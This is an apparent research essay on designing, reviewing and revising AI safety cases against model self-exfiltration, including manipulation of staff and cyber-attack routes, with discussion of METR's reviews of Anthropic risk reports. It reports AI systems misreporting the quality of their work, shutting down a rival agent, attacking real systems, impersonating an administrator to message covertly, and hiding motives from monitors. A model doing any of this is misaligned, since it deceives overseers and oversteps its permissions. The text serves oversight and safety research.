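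Neither design prevents developers from looking mainly for evidence that they are right. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies this confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for outside review. In a monolithic case, the bias may lead the developer to accept an attractive general premise, such as the need for stealth, without searching for exceptions. In a decomposed case, the developer might write long branches where it has good evidence and only a few reassuring paragraphs about manipulation, but this is easier for a reader to spot than an untested premise.

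### Whether there is time for any of this

AI companies release models so quickly that a demanding safety case may be unrealistic whatever its design. One round of review comments on Google DeepMind's argument took about four person-months of work, spread over three months. Anthropic's alignment review of Mythos Preview took 24 hours. A company could hardly recruit participants for a realistic manipulation study in a day, let alone run the study.

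A related criticism is that safety cases encourage bad reasoning. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues partly share this worry and warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case merely approves a decision the company has already made. But they reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so work on it should start well before release.

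Splitting the case also saves time because developers can reuse parts of it. When a new model arrives, they probably have to redo the tests of its persuasiveness, but the list of employees who can move the weights still applies. If a single argument for all routes is based on the model's character, a new model puts the whole argument in doubt.

If the case isn't ready, the developer can restrict the model until it is. After each change, RobotCorp would let an updated agent propose code, but not add that code to the product until the company had repeated its checks. The team also found that it could not support a decision to deploy the agent, so it asked instead whether the company should pay for more safeguards and evidence. A developer that can't complete the manipulation branch could similarly keep the model away from employees who can move the weights.

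These replies answer only part of the objection. No developer is likely to show within a few weeks that the risk from each new model is as low as one in a million, however it organises the argument. But it doesn't take months to check whether a safety case contains any evidence about how staff respond to the model, and a company that finds none can act straight away.

### When each design fits

The choice depends mainly on how much the trunk can support. If *m* is the probability that the model tries to escape in a given year, and *s* is the sum of its chances of success by each route if it does, the developer can meet the example tolerance of 10⁻⁶ by showing that:

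*s* ≤ 10⁻⁶ ÷ *m*

If the developer could show that *m* was below 10⁻⁶, it would not need branches, because even a model certain to succeed if it tried would stay within the tolerance. If *m* were 10⁻⁴, all the routes together could have at most a 1% chance of success. If the developer knew nothing about *m*, it would have to assume that the model would try, and the branches alone would have to meet the tolerance.

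A single argument for all routes fits a model that is plainly too weak to plan an escape or persuade anyone, or a setting where no person or program can move the weights. It would also fit a highly capable model with extremely strong evidence of trustworthiness, but no developer has evidence that strong. A separate argument for each route makes sense when the developer has no reliable evidence about the model's intentions.

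For the strongest models that companies now use internally, a shared argument with separate branches for some routes is usually the better choice. A route needs its own branch if the evidence in the shared argument would look the same whether or not that route were open. Manipulation will usually need one, unless the shared argument includes evidence about how the company's staff respond to the model.

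## Reviewing the case and revising it

A reviewer has to judge whether a safety case with a shared argument and separate branches is finished. The reviewer can find most of the faults described so far by asking five questions. It makes sense to ask them in order, because good evidence in a branch is of little use if the top claim is vague or the list of routes is incomplete.

### Five questions for the reviewer

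A reviewer can check whether the top claim is exact by trying to describe an event that would make it false. This is hard if the claim doesn't say which model or period it covers, or if it uses an adjective instead of stating a tolerance. Sub-claims can be inexact too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, objects that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. A reader therefore can't tell which test results would have counted against the claim.

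The case should name the people who argued that the list of routes is complete, or at least give their professions, and it should describe their method and give a date. It is a bad sign if the case only states that the developer has identified all credible routes, if only security engineers drew up the list, or if the list hasn't changed since the previous model. A developer that searched seriously will usually also have a record of routes it considered and rejected.

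To check that each branch has evidence of its own, the reviewer can cross out everything that appears in more than one branch and read what is left. If the manipulation branch then contains only a description of staff training, nobody has tested how staff respond to the model. METR found a similar weakness in three of Anthropic's eight pathways, which all relied on an alignment assessment that METR considered too insensitive.

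A reviewer can usually tell from the description of a test whether the developer assumed that the other branches were sound. If the model started a cyber-attack test with its ordinary login, the developer assumed that nobody would lend it one with more access. The case has a gap if no other branch supports that assumption. Anthropic argued, for example, that Opus 4.6 would have no higher permissions than a single insider. METR at first objected that the model probably had many more places than any one employee to look for exploits or extra privileges. METR dropped this minor objection after Anthropic revised the report, but the same point applies to manipulation, since a model may talk to far more colleagues than an employee does.

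Which defeaters has the developer recorded and answered? A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, recorded so that someone must answer it. In the manipulation branch, a defeater might concern:

- the claim itself, if an engineer has already lent the model a login;
- the evidence, if participants guessed what a study was about;
- the reasoning, if the study used strangers and the claim is about colleagues.

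The developer can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, narrowing the claim, or openly accepting the doubt and adjusting its confidence to reflect it. An empty list suggests that nobody looked for defeaters. A list with every entry closed is also suspicious, because some doubts about manipulation, such as how staff would respond to blackmail, have no good answer yet.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

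The post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes Anthropic's 2025 pilot as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. METR reviewed both the pilot and the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6.

| | 2025 pilot (Opus 4 and 4.1) | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | About ten weeks | About three weeks |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, answers to a checklist and follow-up questions, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
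| Anthropic's rights over the review | Check before publication; no changes | Redaction and veto; METR rephrased one minor issue |
| Overall conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| List of pathways | Accepted | Accepted |

METR's access to Anthropic helped expose an error that a reviewer with only the finished document could not have found. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning less useful to monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

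METR still thought the pilot overstated what monitoring and alignment tests could show. A model might learn to hide a bad motive, or to recognise a test, without writing this down. But METR did not think this led to significant risk, because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

The objections to the Opus 4.6 report were more serious. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured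 them. A manipulation branch would carry the same risk if it relied on employees' own accounts of their resistance to the model.

METR grades each issue as minor, significant or critical, and lists the issues it dropped after Anthropic revised the report. This is close to a record of defeaters, but METR marks some issues as resolved by private correspondence, so the public can see the doubt but not the full answer. Fewer open issues also doesn't mean the model has become safer. In the pilot, the number of significant issues fell from six to three between versions of METR's review, but Anthropic (2025) describes its edits as clarifying the existing situation rather than introducing new safeguards.

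Neither review addresses whether the model could get an employee to copy its weights. METR found no significant problem specific to the self-exfiltration pathway in either report. Its closest comment was a minor objection in 2025 that Anthropic had given too little attention to how a model might steer the direction of safety research. Such a model would also be influencing people's decisions, but the harm would be slower research rather than an escape.

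METR was judging whether Anthropic's listed pathways carried little risk of catastrophe, so its acceptance of the list is weak evidence that a claim about exfiltration covers every way a model could escape.

METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, before METR's review began. This happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But Anthropic missed the incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August only because it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. A lack of known incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone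 has searched for them thoroughly.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased, slightly more capable model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) puts more weight on behaviour in controlled tests, where Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it raised the rating partly out of caution.

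*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why such incidents matter to the whole argument. Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without Anthropic noticing. Under every pathway, a lack of observed misbehaviour is evidence of safety if this claim is true, but much less reassuring if it is false.

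The post also reports that the argument was affected when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found their behaviour easy to detect, which it took as evidence that it would notice severe misalignment in Claude. It became less confident of this after the hack.

Critics object to what the report leaves out. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts of the AISI incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic has so far only partly addressed this with its September assessment, which covers four incidents in its own tests and says that an assessment of the AISI transcripts is planned. The same post also calls the argument that the eight pathways are sufficient "unsatisfying".

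Anthropic gave one of the critics, Mythos 5, internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the report was. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model called the report mostly candid but objected that it left out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but that doesn't tell readers what the incident was. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) took reassurance from the document, but that reassurance depended on Anthropic not having silently omitted the worst, so the criticism weakens it.

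A developer should be careful when a model reviews the safety case. People can check the model's criticisms against the documents, but if its alignment is in doubt, its praise is no evidence of safety and could be an attempt to influence the human reviewers.

METR's outside review followed on 20 October, more than three months after the end of the period the report covers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

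More access doesn't solve every problem with outside review. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's judgement of that evidence.

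### What should reopen a case

Goemans and colleagues' template requires the developer to revise the safety case when a new kind of attack appears after release. For self-exfiltration, the developer also needs triggers for revision that come before a successful attack.

A new capability result is the easiest trigger to define in advance. The manipulation branch could state the highest success rate in a particular kind of study at which its argument still holds, and any higher result would reopen the branch. METR criticised the Opus 4.6 report for making too few predictions of this kind about long tasks. Even with a threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had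 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Fixed review dates may also need to change. Mother Jones reports that METR concluded AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. At that pace, a developer that reviews its case every six months would see as much AI development between reviews as it would have seen with yearly reviews before.

Developers should reopen a case after an incident even if it caused no harm or happened at another company, but they can't respond to incidents they don't know about. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and made an account that looked like the wiki administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. If other developers had known sooner, they could have asked whether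 their own agents would impersonate a colleague.

Changes in deployment include new tools, new permissions and a higher limit on outgoing data. Reviewers can notice that a change matters only if someone has written down the condition it breaks. METR objected that the Opus 4.6 report had dropped one of the pilot's conditions, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. If another major developer began using Claude at scale, the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker, and nothing in the report would prompt anyone to review that argument.

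The developer may also discover that it described the deployment wrongly, and it should then reopen the case just as it should after a real change to the deployment. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff switched off the bioweapon filters and the logging on platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The February 2026 report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk.

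Readers of a revised safety case need to see what changed. When Anthropic revised its February report on automated research, METR kept its original review available beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A developer could likewise keep the old version of its safety case available and list the changes, so that reviewers can check whether new evidence resolved a doubt or someone just deleted it.

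### Reopening one branch or all of them

Splitting the case by route helps with revision when a new finding concerns only one route. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model tries to escape in a given year. If the model tries, the developer gives it a 0.2% chance of succeeding by manipulation and the same chance by cyber-attack. Then a new study shows that the model is more persuasive than the developer thought, which raises the chance of success by manipulation to 1%. The table gives the resulting yearly risks, leaving out mixed and unlisted routes. All the numbers are invented.

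| | Manipulation | Cyber-attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| After the persuasion study | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| After an incident that raises the chance of an attempt to 1% instead | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The persuasion study raises the total above the example tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but the developer has to reopen only the manipulation branch and any claim about mixed attacks. For instance, the developer could require a second approval before anyone moves the weights, while keeping all its evidence about the software.

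The last row shows how the same structure can mislead. Suppose the incident was an attempt to deceive an engineer, so the developer sends it to the team responsible for manipulation. The team strengthens its safeguards until the manipulation risk falls to 4 × 10⁻⁷. If nobody updates the cyber-attack branch, the developer will report a total of 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the tolerance. The real total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 20 times the tolerance, because the model is now also much more likely to attempt a cyber-attack.

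A developer could easily make this mistake with one of Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 took offensive actions against a real system while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

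This result came from a hacking test, but it is evidence of what the model is willing to do, so it also bears on whether the model would mislead an engineer to finish a task. A developer who assigned it only to the cyber-attack branch and repaired the faulty test environment would leave the manipulation branch out of date. Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were still trying to solve the exercises they had been given. That is a reason to raise the estimated chance of an escape attempt only modestly, but the developer should still apply the new estimate to every branch.

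To avoid the mistake, the developer can label each piece of evidence by whether it concerns the model's willingness to attempt self-exfiltration or its chance of success by a particular route. Any new finding about willingness would then go first to whoever maintains the shared argument, who would have to reopen every branch that depends on it.
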